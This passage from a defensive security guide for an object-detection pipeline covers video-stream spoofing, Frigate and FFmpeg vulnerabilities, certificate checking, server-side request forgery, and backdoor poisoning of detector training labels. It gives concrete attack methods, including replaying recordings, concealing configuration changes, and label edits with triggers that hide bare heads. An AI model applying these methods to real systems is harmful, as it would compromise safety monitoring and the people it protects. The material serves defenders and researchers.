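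RTMP, the Real-Time Messaging Protocol, comes from the Flash era, and people now use it mostly to send video to streaming services. It carries commands, sound and pictures over a single connection and splits them into chunks that the receiver has to reassemble.

### What the protocols leave unprotected

Plain RTSP, RTP and RTMP don't encrypt anything, so anyone who can capture the traffic can watch the video. Cameras that require an RTSP password use either basic or digest authentication. Basic authentication sends the password in a form that an eavesdropper can read. Digest authentication sends a value calculated from the password and a number the camera has just supplied, so an eavesdropper has to guess the password. Neither method gives the detector a reliable way to check that it has reached the right camera. RTMP has no standard login, and many servers rely on a secret stream name in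 the address.

The detector needs the camera's password each time it connects, so the password usually sits in plain text in a configuration file or a list of stream addresses. It can also end up in logs.

RTSPS and RTMPS run RTSP and RTMP inside TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. TLS hides the traffic and, if the client checks the camera's certificate, prevents another machine from impersonating the camera. RTSPS doesn't automatically encrypt RTP packets sent outside the TLS connection. The source code in CIRCL's *FFmpeg SSRF & Protocol Smuggling via RTSP-to-HTTP Redirection* shows that FFmpeg avoids this by requiring the video to travel inside the encrypted connection.

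| Protocol | Path of the video | Encrypted | Detector can verify the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTSP | Separate RTP packets, or inside the RTSP connection | No | No |
| RTSPS in FFmpeg | Inside the RTSP connection | Yes | Yes, by certificate |
| RTMP | Inside the RTMP connection | No | No |
| RTMPS | Inside the RTMPS connection | Yes | Yes, by certificate |

### Replacing the picture

An attacker who can redirect traffic between a camera and the detector could record ten minutes of an empty building site, then send the detector that recording instead of the live stream. The detector would return an empty list, which is correct for the frames it receives. A check on the age of the latest frame wouldn't detect the replay, because the recorded frames arrive in new packets.

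Changing the camera's address in the detector's settings has the same effect and requires no interference with the traffic. In *Securing our home labs*, MacLaren and Rosillo (2023) demonstrated most of this attack on Frigate, an open-source video recorder with built-in object detection. They wrote a web page that sent a new configuration to their own Frigate server. The configuration's only camera was a looped video file of a car stopping. The page saved the configuration without restarting Frigate, but the same request had a restart option that would have applied it.

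The attack worked on version 0.12.1, which had no login by default and accepted changes requested by any web page open in a user's browser, a weakness called cross-site request forgery. The attacker could be outside the firm's network, as long as someone on it visited the malicious page. The page's script could then try one local address after another until it found Frigate on its usual port. MacLaren and Rosillo add that a separate login service in front of Frigate would not necessarily have prevented this.

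INCIBE's *CVE-2023-45672* (2023), which covers a related flaw in the same settings pages, gives stricter conditions for an attack. The attacker would have to know very specific information about the server and trick a logged-in user into clicking a link. These conditions seem too strict, because the address-scanning script can find the server by itself and a default installation has no login. Frigate's developers fixed both flaws in version 0.13.0 Beta 3.

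MacLaren and Rosillo also describe a way to hide the change. The attacker reads the original configuration, restarts Frigate with an altered one, and then restores the original file without restarting. An owner who opens the file sees the right camera addresses while Frigate is still using the attacker's. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's replies, so an attacker would probably need direct access to the network to copy the original.

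The helmet firm could test whether a stream is live by placing a small lamp in each camera's view and switching it on at random times. If the lamp doesn't light up in the picture, the stream is delayed, frozen or fake. This test can detect a replayed recording, but not tampering by an attacker who can edit live video.

### Malformed packets

A hostile camera can also attack the code that receives the stream. CVE-2026-135721, one of the newest FFmpeg flaws that Debian lists as unrepaired, is an endless loop in an RTP function in versions before 9.1. FFmpeg can both send and receive RTP, so operators should check whether a flaw affects receiving before assuming it threatens a detector.

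CVE-2026-64834, which Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64834 FFmpeg* (2026) recorded on July 22, is an endless loop in FFmpeg's code for receiving RTP streams that carry ASF, an old Microsoft media format. According to JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1176*, it affects FFmpeg 0.6.3 to 8.1.2 and has a severity of 8.7 out of 10. FFmpeg takes the format from the camera's description of its stream, and a hostile device can announce ASF. A firm may therefore be exposed even if its cameras all send H.264 video.

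An endless loop can be harder to notice than a crash. The process keeps running, so a supervisor that restarts only crashed programs won't restart it. Checking the age of the latest frame does help here, because no new frames arrive.

On May 3, 2026, FFmpeg received three repairs to its streaming code within 37 minutes, all for flaws that depthfirst had reported:

- **RTP:** Some MPEG-4 packets begin with a section whose length the packet itself states. FFmpeg's *avformat/rtpdec_mpeg4* (2026) rejects a stated length of zero, which could make the program read outside the packet's data.
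- **RTSP:** A camera can give a track's control address relative to a base address. FFmpeg looked at the base address's last character without checking that there was one, so an empty address made it read outside the text. FFmpeg's *avformat/rtsp* (2026) adds the check.
- **RTMP:** Some servers ask for a fingerprint of the Flash player file. FFmpeg could try to read an eight-byte header from a compressed file shorter than that, as FFmpeg's *avformat/rtmpproto* (2026) explains. The flaw is in reading this file, not in reading RTMP packets, so few detectors are likely to be exposed to it.

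depthfirst puts the total cost of finding its 21 FFmpeg flaws at about $1,000 and dates several of them back 15 to 20 years. At that price, an attacker with modest funds could run a similar search.

Reading outside a buffer usually causes a crash or leaks data, but errors in stream protocols have also led to code execution. *Heap-overflow in rtmppkt.c results Remote Code Execution* (paulch, 2016) reports a buffer overflow in FFmpeg's RTMP packet code and a working exploit for it. The attacker first had to make FFmpeg connect to a server they controlled. The flaw was marked as fixed on December 6, 2016.

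The process that receives a stream needs the same isolation as the worker that decodes photographs, except that it also needs network access to its camera. A firewall should limit that access to the camera's address and port.

### A stream entry that runs a command

Frigate uses go2rtc to handle streams. A stream entry is usually a camera address, but it can also be "exec:" followed by a command that is supposed to produce video. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25643* (2026) explains that Frigate passed such entries on unchecked and go2rtc ran the commands without restrictions. Frigate 0.16.4 fixed this.

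Like the "download" field of a dataset YAML, this field is designed to allow code. It does so because some unusual cameras need a helper program to convert their video.

Only an administrator could exploit the flaw, unless the owner had exposed Frigate to the internet without a login, in which case anyone could. An administrator already controls Frigate, but not necessarily the server it runs on. OSV's *CVE-2026-25643* (2026) rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 even though it requires an administrator's account, and its title includes "Container Escape", which means an attacker could get from Frigate's container to the host machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-25643* (2026) lists running with unnecessary privileges among the weaknesses, and an operator can reduce those privileges without waiting for a new version.

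### Four flaws in one recorder

Frigate combines configuration files, a web interface and camera connections, so a weakness in one can expose the others. In the YAML flaw of 2023, for example, settings that users changed in a local file, on a web page or through an API all went to the same YAML loader, which could build arbitrary Python objects. Frigate also lacked protection against requests from other sites, so a malicious web page could use the flaw to run code on the recorder.

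Frigate later added user accounts, and two of its 2026 flaws concern them. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33124* (2026) reports that changing a password didn't end existing sessions. Someone with a stolen session could stay logged in after the owner reset the password, or change the password to take over the account. OSV's *CVE-2026-33469* (2026) reports that version 0.17.0 let any logged-in user read the full configuration, including the cameras' passwords, through the same route that had been open to everyone in 2023.

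| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Result | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-45672 | A web page visited by someone on the network | Code execution | Before 0.13.0 Beta 3 |
| CVE-2026-25643 | An administrator, or anyone if there is no login | Commands on the server | Before 0.16.4 |
| CVE-2026-33124 | Anyone with a stolen session | Lasting control of an account | Before 0.17.0-beta1 |
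| CVE-2026-33469 | Any logged-in user | Camera passwords | 0.17.0 |

On Frigate 0.16.3, an attacker with an administrator's stolen session could take over the account and then add a stream entry that ran commands. Upgrading to 0.17.0 blocked this attack. But if the helmet firm gave a subcontractor an account only for watching the cameras, the subcontractor could now read every camera's password. If the subcontractor also had network access to the cameras, they could connect directly and bypass the limits on their Frigate account.

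### Is a separate camera network enough?

Installers often put cameras on a separate network and treat its traffic as trusted. The separation keeps visitors and office computers away from the cameras, which tend to get security updates late or never. It also makes unencrypted RTSP harder to intercept.

But the cameras share that network with the recorder and any laptop an installer plugs in. A stranger may also be able to unplug the cable from a camera on a pole at the edge of a building site and connect it to another device. Crighton and colleagues' "network insider" therefore doesn't have to be an employee or someone who has broken into an office computer.

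The recorder usually also connects to the office network so that people can watch the video. An attack can cross from one network to the other even if no traffic passes directly between them. The malicious web page in the 2023 demonstration would have reached Frigate through an office worker's browser, so isolating the cameras would not have stopped it.

An attack can also start from a camera. RTSP lets a camera redirect a client to another address. According to CIRCL, FFmpeg didn't check that the new address was also an RTSP address, so a hostile camera could make the recorder connect to a web service on the office network. This is a form of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses. The attack worked even when the operator had removed HTTP from FFmpeg's list of permitted protocols. FFmpeg's developers merged the fix on February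 26, 2026, for version 8.1.

The likely damage is smaller than the entry's severity of 7.2 suggests. The camera doesn't receive the reply, though an attacker controlling it can use the response time to guess which services exist. FFmpeg also sends an RTSP request, which some text-based services might misinterpret as a command. According to the entry, attackers could steal cloud credentials if the recorder shows them FFmpeg's error messages, but its test doesn't demonstrate this, because the imitation cloud service answers FFmpeg's request with an error and would return credentials only for an ordinary web request.

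A separate network is therefore worth having, but it also needs rules restricting traffic within it. The helmet firm should block cameras from contacting one another or opening connections to the recorder, and give each camera its own password. If the stream worker can reach only its own camera, the redirect fails even with an old copy of FFmpeg. The web interface should run in a separate process, under an account that can't read the camera passwords.

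### Secure protocols and warnings

Crighton and colleagues recommended in 2023 that YOLOv7 support RTSPS and RTMPS. They also wanted its documentation to warn users that the program didn't sufficiently protect them against untrusted webcam streams. Their table of connections has no entry for video travelling from a camera to the deployed detector, so a team that adapts the table should add one.

Current detectors only partly implement this advice. Ultralytics' list of stream types for YOLO26 doesn't include the secure variants. FFmpeg supports RTSPS, so the only obstacle may be the detector's own check of the address. An engineer should test a secure address with the installed version before buying cameras. Frigate has made more progress on access control. It once had no login, but now has accounts and separate roles.

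Many cameras offer only unencrypted RTSP. The firm can place a small gateway beside each of these cameras to receive the stream over a short cable and forward it over an encrypted connection. The gateway needs updates as well, because it parses the same packets.

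## URLs, HTTP downloads and TLS certificates

Besides camera addresses, the helmet project uses URLs for its initial weights, its dataset archive and, in an NDJSON dataset, each image. A URL from an untrusted source is dangerous because the server at that address can send a malicious file, and because the URL can make the detector's machine send a request to somewhere the attacker couldn't reach directly.

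### Dataset links without encryption

YOLOv7's instructions link to ZIP archives of the COCO training, validation and test images over plain HTTP. HTTP does not encrypt data or prove where a reply came from. In finding 6, Crighton and colleagues point out that an attacker on the same network could intercept and change such a download. In their example, the attacker alters the training data so that the finished model recognizes things the way the attacker wants.

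The attacker needs to be between the user and the server, for example by controlling the wireless router in a site office. The user would see the download finish normally.

The reviewers recommend changing the links to HTTPS and checking the rest of the code for HTTP links. HTTPS works only if the image server has a valid certificate for its name. Otherwise users get an error, and some will respond by turning off the certificate check.

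The reviewers rate finding 6 as low severity, which is hard to reconcile with their reasoning about finding 7. They rate finding 7 low because it affects the model only during detection, and add that it would be more severe if it let an attacker poison training data, which finding 6 does.

### What TLS, checksums and signatures prove

HTTPS is HTTP inside TLS. If the client checks the server's certificate, TLS proves that the data came from the named host and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't show how the file got onto that host, so the certificate check still passes if an intruder replaces an archive on the server or a new owner registers the domain after it expires.

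A SHA-256 checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum, so a match shows that the download is identical to the file used to calculate the expected value. That value has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. An engineer who calculates it from the first download can detect later changes, but not whether the first copy was already malicious.

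The publisher creates a digital signature by signing the file's checksum with a private key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved the file, but users still have to know which key, or which publisher's identity, to expect.

| Protection | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TLS with a certificate check | The data came unaltered from the named host | A malicious file on that host |
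| Checksum | The file is identical to a known one | A known file that was malicious from the start |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | A stolen key; a malicious file that the publisher signed unknowingly |

Neither HTTPS nor an attestation proves that a file is harmless. The first malicious Ultralytics packages of December 2024 came from PyPI over HTTPS with genuine attestations, because the attacker had corrupted the build before the signing step.

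The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool signs a manifest of checksums for every file in a model's folder, so a user can detect changes to settings files as well as weights. But the publisher has to sign the model and the user has to check the signature, because PyTorch's loading function doesn't check it. Ultralytics lists several safeguards for its YOLO package, including code scanning and a bill of materials (a list of software components) with every release, but signed weights aren't among them. For now, the helmet firm should record the checksum of each weights file it approves and compare it before every load.

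### How a program checks a certificate

A certificate links a host name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organization that checks who controls a name, signs it. When a client connects over TLS, the check goes roughly like this:

1. The server sends its certificate, usually with the certificates of one or more intermediate authorities.
2. The client follows the signatures from the server's certificate up to an authority in its own list of trusted ones. This list is often a file, called a CA file.
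3. The client checks that the certificates are in date and that each authority had permission to issue the next one.
4. The client compares the host name in the URL with the names in the server's certificate.
5. The server signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. Certificates are public, so this step stops an attacker from simply copying one.

If the client skips these checks, the connection is still encrypted, but the other end may be an attacker. The attacker can decrypt the traffic, read or change it, and pass it on to the real server over a second connection without either side noticing.

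If a CA file lacks the right authority, valid connections fail, which is inconvenient but safe. If it includes an authority that an attacker controls, the attacker can issue a certificate for any host name and the client will accept it. A CA file therefore needs the same protection from tampering as the program itself.

Developers have sometimes left out the host name comparison. When Storsjö added certificate checking to FFmpeg, builds that used OpenSSL checked only that the right authority had signed the certificate, not that it belonged to the intended server. If the helmet firm's own authority issued a certificate to each of its cameras, someone who extracted the key from one stolen camera could impersonate all the others unless the client also compared host names.

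### Certificate files for the Triton client

The YOLOv7 inventory lists certificate files because the client program that sends images to a Triton server accepts them. The user can supply a private key, a certificate chain and a file of root certificates. The root certificates determine which servers the client trusts. The key and chain identify the client, so that the server can reject unknown clients. The client uses encryption only if the user enables it.

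An attacker who replaces the root certificates and redirects the traffic could receive every picture from the building site and return an empty list of detections. Only an administrator should be able to change the root certificate file, and only the client's account should be able to read the private key.

### FFmpeg's default and OpenCV's old copies

FFmpeg began verifying certificates by default in version 9.0, released on August 4, 2026 according to Open Source For You's *FFmpeg 9.0 ‘Lei’ Released With Expanded GPU Hardware Acceleration* (2026). Earlier versions encrypted HTTPS and RTSPS connections but accepted any certificate unless the user turned verification on.

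Storsjö had left the check off because some systems had no list of trusted authorities, and it stayed off by default for years. When a new release of the mbedTLS library made verification mandatory in TLS 1.3, FFmpeg's developers made the software fall back to TLS 1.2 whenever verification was off (sfan5, 2024, *lavf/tls_mbedtls*).

Rothenpieler (2025), in *FFmpeg 8.0 Release*, proposed verifying TLS certificates by default and noted that the lack of verification had surprised people. George, in the same source, objected that users have a right to reach sites with self-signed or invalid certificates, such as their own test servers, and wanted at least one release in which a failed check didn't end the connection. Both points are reasonable, but users can't protect themselves if they don't know that the check is off, and those who need an exception can turn it off for one connection.

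FFmpeg's developers changed the default to verify TLS certificates in August 2025, but the code in Rothenpieler (2025), in *avformat/tls*, keeps verification off by default until version 63 of libavformat, the FFmpeg library that opens files and streams. Linux Today's *FFmpeg 8.0 “Huffman” Released with AV1 Vulkan Encoder, VVC VA-API Decoding* credits FFmpeg 8.0 with the new default, but the whole 8 series uses an older libavformat. *FFmpeg 9.0* confirms that the change took effect only with the move to libavformat 63.

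FFmpeg's RTSP code also didn't pass any TLS options to the code that makes the encrypted connection, so an RTSPS user who asked for certificate verification wouldn't have got it. A patch sent to FFmpeg's mailing list in June 2025 adds the missing options. RTSPS uses the same TLS code as HTTPS, so it gets the safe default in version 9.0.

Upgrading FFmpeg on the machine doesn't change the copy inside OpenCV's Python packages. Version 5.0.0.93, released a month before FFmpeg 9.0, accounted for 47.6 per cent of a quarter's downloads, according to pepy.tech's *opencv-python*. Pepy.tech lists 4.14.0.94, dated July 29, as the latest version. Neither version can contain FFmpeg 9.0. *opencv 4.13.0 ffmpeg 9.0.patch* (Locash, 2026) shows that OpenCV's code also needed changes to work with FFmpeg 9.0.

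A team should therefore assume that OpenCV doesn't check certificates unless the libavformat file inside the installed package is major version 63 or higher.

Turning on certificate verification in an old copy of FFmpeg may not be enough. FFmpeg (2025) records two fixes for builds that use OpenSSL. One makes FFmpeg check the host name against the certificate. The other loads the system's list of certificate authorities. Before that fix, verification failed unless the user supplied a CA file.

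The helmet firm can avoid the problem for images and video files by downloading them with a Python library such as Requests, which verifies certificates by default, and then passing them to the decoder worker. For live cameras, it needs a recent version of FFmpeg or a gateway that checks certificates.

Many cameras come with self-signed certificates, so their streams may stop working after an upgrade to FFmpeg 9.0. Turning verification off would restore the streams, but FFmpeg would again accept any certificate. A better solution is for the firm to run its own certificate authority, issue a certificate to each camera and give FFmpeg the matching CA file.

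### Requests from inside the network

Suppose the helmet firm offers a web service that downloads a photograph from an address the user submits, runs the detector on it and returns the picture with boxes drawn on it. A subcontractor submits the address of a camera in the firm's head office, which publishes its latest picture on a local web page. The subcontractor's laptop can't reach that camera, but the service can, so it fetches the picture, draws boxes around the people in the office and sends it back. This is server-side request forgery, and it is worse here because the service returns the picture to the attacker.

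Another common target is the metadata service that cloud providers run at a fixed internal address, 169.254.169.254. It can give temporary access keys to programs on the machine. Its reply is text, so the detector would fail to decode it as an image, and the attacker would get the keys only if the error message included the reply. Some metadata services reject requests that lack a special header, which an ordinary image download wouldn't include.

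An attacker may benefit even without seeing the reply, because some old devices restart or change a setting when they receive a simple web request.

The address a user submits may not be a web address. If the service passes it directly to OpenCV, FFmpeg may open it, and FFmpeg allows all protocols by default, according to its documentation. These include local files, so a user could submit the path of a video on the server's own disk. The operator has to set an FFmpeg option to restrict the protocols.

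### An attacker's model in TorchServe

A forged request could make a TorchServe server run an attacker's model. TorchServe's management interface lets an administrator register a model or workflow by giving a URL. SonicWall says the server fetched any URL it received and unpacked the archive that came back. A TorchServe archive can include both weights and Python code for handling requests, so whoever wrote the archive could run code on the server.

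A setting called allowed_urls should restrict these addresses, but its default value permitted all of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) lists versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 as affected. The flaw was more serious because registering models was not limited to administrators. According to Oligo Security's *ShellTorch*, the management interface was also open to the public without a login. Oligo Security's *ShellTorch Explained* reports thousands of exposed servers, including some at very large organizations. Oligo had told the maintainers, Amazon and Meta, about the problem in July 2023.

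NVD's *CVE-2023-43654* classifies the flaw as SSRF. This is correct but understates the danger, because the worst damage came from the file the server received. An attacker could host a malicious archive on a public server and didn't need to reach any internal system.

Tenable's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) describes the fix in version 0.8.2 as a warning shown when the operator uses the default value of allowed_urls. SonicWall also credits that release with stricter input validation, but the official description mentions only the warning. An operator who upgrades but ignores the warning may still have a server that accepts any address. The official description also says there are no known workarounds, but an operator can set allowed_urls and block outside access to the management interface without upgrading.

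The setting takes regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A carelessly written pattern can accept an attacker's address as well as the intended one.

### Finding 7 and the test for YouTube addresses

YOLOv7 makes this kind of mistake when it decides whether a video address belongs to YouTube. It searches the whole address for "youtube.com/" or "youtu.be/", but an attacker can put that text in a parameter at the end of an address on any other site. In Crighton and colleagues' example, a user follows such a link, the model performs badly on a tainted video, and the user wastes time debugging it.

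Only the host determines which server receives the request:

| Address, without "https://" | Contains "youtube.com/" | Host | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `www.youtube.com/watch?v=abc` | Yes | `www.youtube.com` | Accept |
| `attacker.example/clip?x=youtube.com/` | Yes | `attacker.example` | Refuse |
| `notyoutube.com/clip` | Yes | `notyoutube.com` | Refuse |
| `youtube.com.attacker.example/clip` | No | `youtube.com.attacker.example` | Refuse |

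Checking only part of the host also fails. A test that the host begins with "youtube.com" would accept `youtube.com.attacker.example`, and a test that it ends with "youtube.com" would accept `notyoutube.com`. The program should split the address with a standard parser, such as Python's `urlsplit` function, convert the host to lower case and require an exact match with a name on a short list. It should also require HTTPS and refuse addresses that contain a username or an unexpected port.

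A correct comparison wouldn't by itself have protected the user in the reviewers' example, because YOLOv7 uses the test only to choose how to open the video. It passes any address that fails the test straight to OpenCV, so the attacker could have used an ordinary link. To restrict where videos come from, the program has to refuse every host that isn't on a list of allowed hosts.

Even a complete host name can be too broad, because anyone can upload to YouTube, GitHub or Hugging Face. For weights and datasets, the list should also specify the account and repository.

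The code scanner CodeQL has a rule for this exact mistake, and Ultralytics now lists it among the tools it uses.

### Ultralytics' platform addresses

Ultralytics' library uses a short form beginning with "ul://" for models and datasets on the company's own platform, and converts the platform's ordinary web addresses to this form. The code in Ultralytics' reference for checks.py checks that an address starts with the platform's full address, including the slash that ends the host name. Without that slash, the check would also accept a longer host name that begins with the platform's.

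The library requires exactly three parts after "ul://", such as a username, a project and a model, and sends its request to the platform's fixed address. That text determines the model but not the server, so the user's API key goes only to Ultralytics. If the platform returns an error, the library shows at most 500 characters of its message. It discards any other error page, because one from a network proxy might repeat the user's credentials.

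If the request succeeds, the platform returns a "signed URL" for a .pt or NDJSON file. The signature proves only that the holder has permission to download the file, not who made the weights or whether anyone has changed them. A "ul://" address also has no version or checksum, so the same address could later lead to different weights.

For an NDJSON dataset, a check on the "ul://" address also doesn't cover the image URLs in its records.

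### Redirects and changing name lookups

A service can check an address correctly and still connect to the wrong machine if an attacker submits the address of a public server that redirects to the office camera. Many HTTP clients follow redirects by default. The service should either refuse redirects or apply the full check to each new address and limit how many it follows.

FFmpeg's developers merged the fix that stops a camera from redirecting FFmpeg to a web service. Eight days later, they changed the RTSP code again to address redirects to protocols that the operator had blocked (FFmpeg, 2026).

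Name lookups create a similar gap, which an attack called DNS rebinding exploits. Before connecting, a program asks the domain name system (DNS) for the numerical address of a host name. If the service looks up the attacker's host name during its check, the attacker's DNS server can return a harmless public address. When the HTTP client looks up the same name a moment later, the server returns the address of the office camera.

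To prevent it, the service should look up the name once, check every IP address returned, and connect to one it has approved. It should still check the certificate against the original host name. Comparing addresses as text is unreliable because the same address can be written in several ways, but Python's ipaddress module can convert them to a standard form and identify private ranges.

Certificate checks also help against DNS rebinding. The office camera doesn't have a valid certificate for the attacker's host name, so an HTTPS connection to it fails before the service sends its request. A client that accepts any certificate doesn't have this protection. Certificate checks don't stop redirects, because the new address can name the camera directly or switch to plain HTTP.

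All these precautions are lost if the service checks a URL and then passes it to OpenCV, because FFmpeg does its own lookup and follows redirects itself. The helmet firm should use a small, separate downloader for everything. It should accept only HTTPS, check each address, limit the size and time of each download, and save the file under a name it generates. A firewall should block the downloader from all private addresses, which protects the firm even if the downloader's own checks are faulty.

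For weights and datasets, the downloader should also have a list of approved sources and compare each file with its recorded checksum. It can fetch the images listed in an NDJSON dataset before training begins. The training machine can then run without internet access, so a malicious record can't make it contact any outside server.

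## Poisoned data in well-formed files

Suppose the helmet firm has checked every archive against its checksum, decoded every image in an isolated process and removed the code from its dataset file. Its detector may still learn to treat a bare head as a helmet, because none of these steps checks whether the labels are correct.

### Labels made of boxes

An image classifier is trained on one label per image, so an attacker who poisons its training data can only make it choose the wrong label. A detector's label is a list of boxes, so the attacker has more options. Deleting a box trains the network to ignore an object, adding one trains it to report something that isn't there, and changing a box's class number trains it to misname what it finds.

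Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, turned these edits into four backdoor attacks. Their attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and has no control over how anyone trains with it. The trigger is a small chessboard pattern, blended into some of the pictures at half strength, and the attacker edits the labels of those pictures to match:

- To make an object appear, the attacker puts the trigger at a random place and adds a "person" box around it.
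- To change one object's class, the attacker puts the trigger in the corner of its box and changes the row's class to "person".
- To change every object's class, the attacker puts one trigger in the top left corner of the picture and changes all the rows.
- To make people vanish, the attacker puts a trigger on each person and deletes that person's row.

### From a label row to a learned rule

Suppose a training picture from the helmet project shows two workers. One wears a helmet. The other is bareheaded and has a round orange sticker on the collar. The label file has two rows:

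`0 0.250 0.300 0.080 0.100`

`6 0.700 0.350 0.080 0.100`

The second row describes the bare head. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and high, the box's centre is 0.700 × 640 = 448 pixels from the left and 0.350 × 640 = 224 pixels from the top, and the box measures about 51 by 64 pixels. An attacker could edit this row in three ways:

| Edit | Result in the label file | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
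| Change the class | `0 0.700 0.350 0.080 0.100` | A bare head above the sticker is a helmet |
| Delete the row | Only the first row remains | A bare head above the sticker is background |
| Add a row | Both rows, and `0 0.700 0.440 0.050 0.060` | The sticker is a helmet |

All three files are valid. The first two edits silence the alarm for the worker with the sticker. The third adds a false helmet to the count, but the detector still reports the bare head.

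A simplified calculation shows why training picks up the rule. Suppose the dataset has 200 bare heads without the sticker, all correctly labelled, and 12 with the sticker, all labelled "helmet". For each head, the network gives a probability *p* to the class in the label file, and training penalizes it by −ln *p*. A network that ignored the sticker could do no better than give every bare head a 12 in 212 chance (5.7 per cent) of being a helmet. Its total penalty would be

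12 × 2.87 + 200 × 0.058 ≈ 46.

A network can bring the penalty close to zero by using the sticker to separate the two groups. Training lowers the penalty, so it favours a network with this backdoor. If nobody in the validation pictures wears the sticker, the firm's accuracy score won't reveal the backdoor.

### What the experiments found

Later studies changed the trigger and gave the attacker different powers. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) altered labels but no pictures. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) and *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who trains the model and then gives it to the victim.

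In the table below, the success rate is the share of triggered objects or video frames for which the detector did what the attacker wanted. Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 100. The mAP loss is how much lower the poisoned model scores on ordinary pictures. The studies calculate mAP in different ways, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

| Study and goal | Trigger | Training images altered | Success rate | Loss of mAP |
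|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan: a person appears | Chessboard, 9 pixels wide | 10% | 95–98% | Under 10% |
| Chan: an object becomes a person | Chessboard, 29 pixels wide | 30% | 59–88% | Under 10% |
| Chan: a person vanishes | Chessboard, 29 pixels wide | 20% | 55–80% | Under 10% |
| Zhao: a person vanishes or becomes a stop sign | A person under an umbrella | 1.5%, labels only | 95–99.7% | At most 0.9 points |
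| Dunnett: any object vanishes | Blue square | 50% | 97–98% | 0.9–6.0 points |
| Liu: six different goals | Photographs of a mug | 30% or 70% | 79–99.6% | 0.1–7.8 points |

The umbrella attack is a risk for any team that pays outsiders to label its images with bounding boxes. Zhao and colleagues searched the labels of COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes, for people whose box began within the height of an umbrella's box and fitted within its width. They found 1,779 such images out of 118,287 and changed or deleted the "person" rows in the labels. They then trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with nearly all the default settings. Training started from Ultralytics' official weights, so clean initial weights did not protect the models.

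The attack was tested on nine phone videos of real people with real umbrellas, in light from indoor to strong sun and at distances of up to 17 metres. It still worked in at least 95 per cent of frames on average when the umbrella moved around. It also went off in up to 11 per cent of frames where the umbrella was slightly out of position. The videos show only a few people and umbrellas, so the success rate on a busy street could be lower.

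YOLOv3 makes its predictions on several grids, and the researchers found that only a coarser one responded to the trigger. Each cell of that grid covers enough of the picture to include both the person and the umbrella. A sticker on a collar could influence the label of the head above it in the same way.

A backdoor can work with few poisoned pictures. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports a success rate of 58 per cent with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, 78 per cent with 2 per cent and 85 per cent with 5 per cent. Poisoning half the data raised it only to 90 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 54.9 and 55.8, so a normal score doesn't show whether a backdoor is present. Zhao and colleagues found that their success rate levelled off once more than 0.9 per cent of the pictures were poisoned. That would be eight of the helmet project's 800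 training images. But 0.9 per cent of COCO is more than 1,000 pictures, and eight may be too few for a network to learn from.

Some early success rates are misleading because a detector can draw two boxes around one object. Dunnett and colleagues found that models with Chan and colleagues' class-changing backdoor often did so. On COCO, more than 99 per cent of triggered objects received a box with the attacker's class, but 45 to 76 per cent also kept a box with the correct class. A helmet alarm would still go off in those cases, because it responds to any "no_helmet" box.

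To suppress the correct box, Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty to the training calculation:

−ln[1 − σ(*z* − τ)]

Here *z* is the network's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty applies only to boxes that closely match an object with the trigger. It is about 0.007 when *z* is five below τ and about 5 when *z* is five above it, so the network learns to keep the true class's score low. The penalty reduced the share of objects that still had a correct box to between 1.5 and 3.2 per cent. Only the person who runs the training can add such a penalty, so this attack threatens people who download a model or outsource its training.

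Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector, though their results for YOLOv5 on traffic signs are a partial exception. When the trigger was in a fixed place on the sign, the older data-only attack changed the class of 97 per cent of signs and left the correct box on only 3 per cent, outperforming their new method. It succeeded on 82 per cent of photographs of real signs with real stickers. Data alone was much less effective at making the detector miss signs, working for about 65 per cent of them with the trigger in a fixed place and about 20 per cent with it in a random place.

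Zhao and colleagues' much better results don't necessarily contradict this. They attacked a single class and used a large object as the trigger, while Dunnett and colleagues used a square at most 24 pixels wide to try to hide any kind of sign.

Liu and colleagues tried to make a backdoor trigger work anywhere in a picture. When they trained with a pattern in the top left corner, the backdoor succeeded 94 per cent of the time there but averaged only 21 per cent across the whole picture. They then trained with photographs of a mug from many angles, at many sizes and positions, and the average rose to 91 per cent. They measured this by pasting the mug into COCO pictures, which is weaker evidence than video of a real object. Their detector was a DETR, a different type of network from YOLO. They poisoned 30 or 70 per cent of the data, which is realistic only for someone who controls the whole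 training set.

*Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used a T-shirt bought online as the trigger for a backdoor. People wearing it disappeared from the detector's output in up to 100 per cent of cases under most conditions. When the victim had further trained a pretrained model that already contained the backdoor, wearers disappeared in 78 per cent of cases on average.

### Buying a piece of somebody else's dataset

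An attacker can poison some image datasets by buying expired domain names, without bribing an annotator or breaking into a server. Many of the largest image datasets are lists of links, each with a caption or label, because copying the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was made, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Anyone who buys one can put any picture at the old address, and the dataset's users will download it and pair it with the original label.

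Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who download from it see different pictures. They looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale:

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
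|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | At least 7 |
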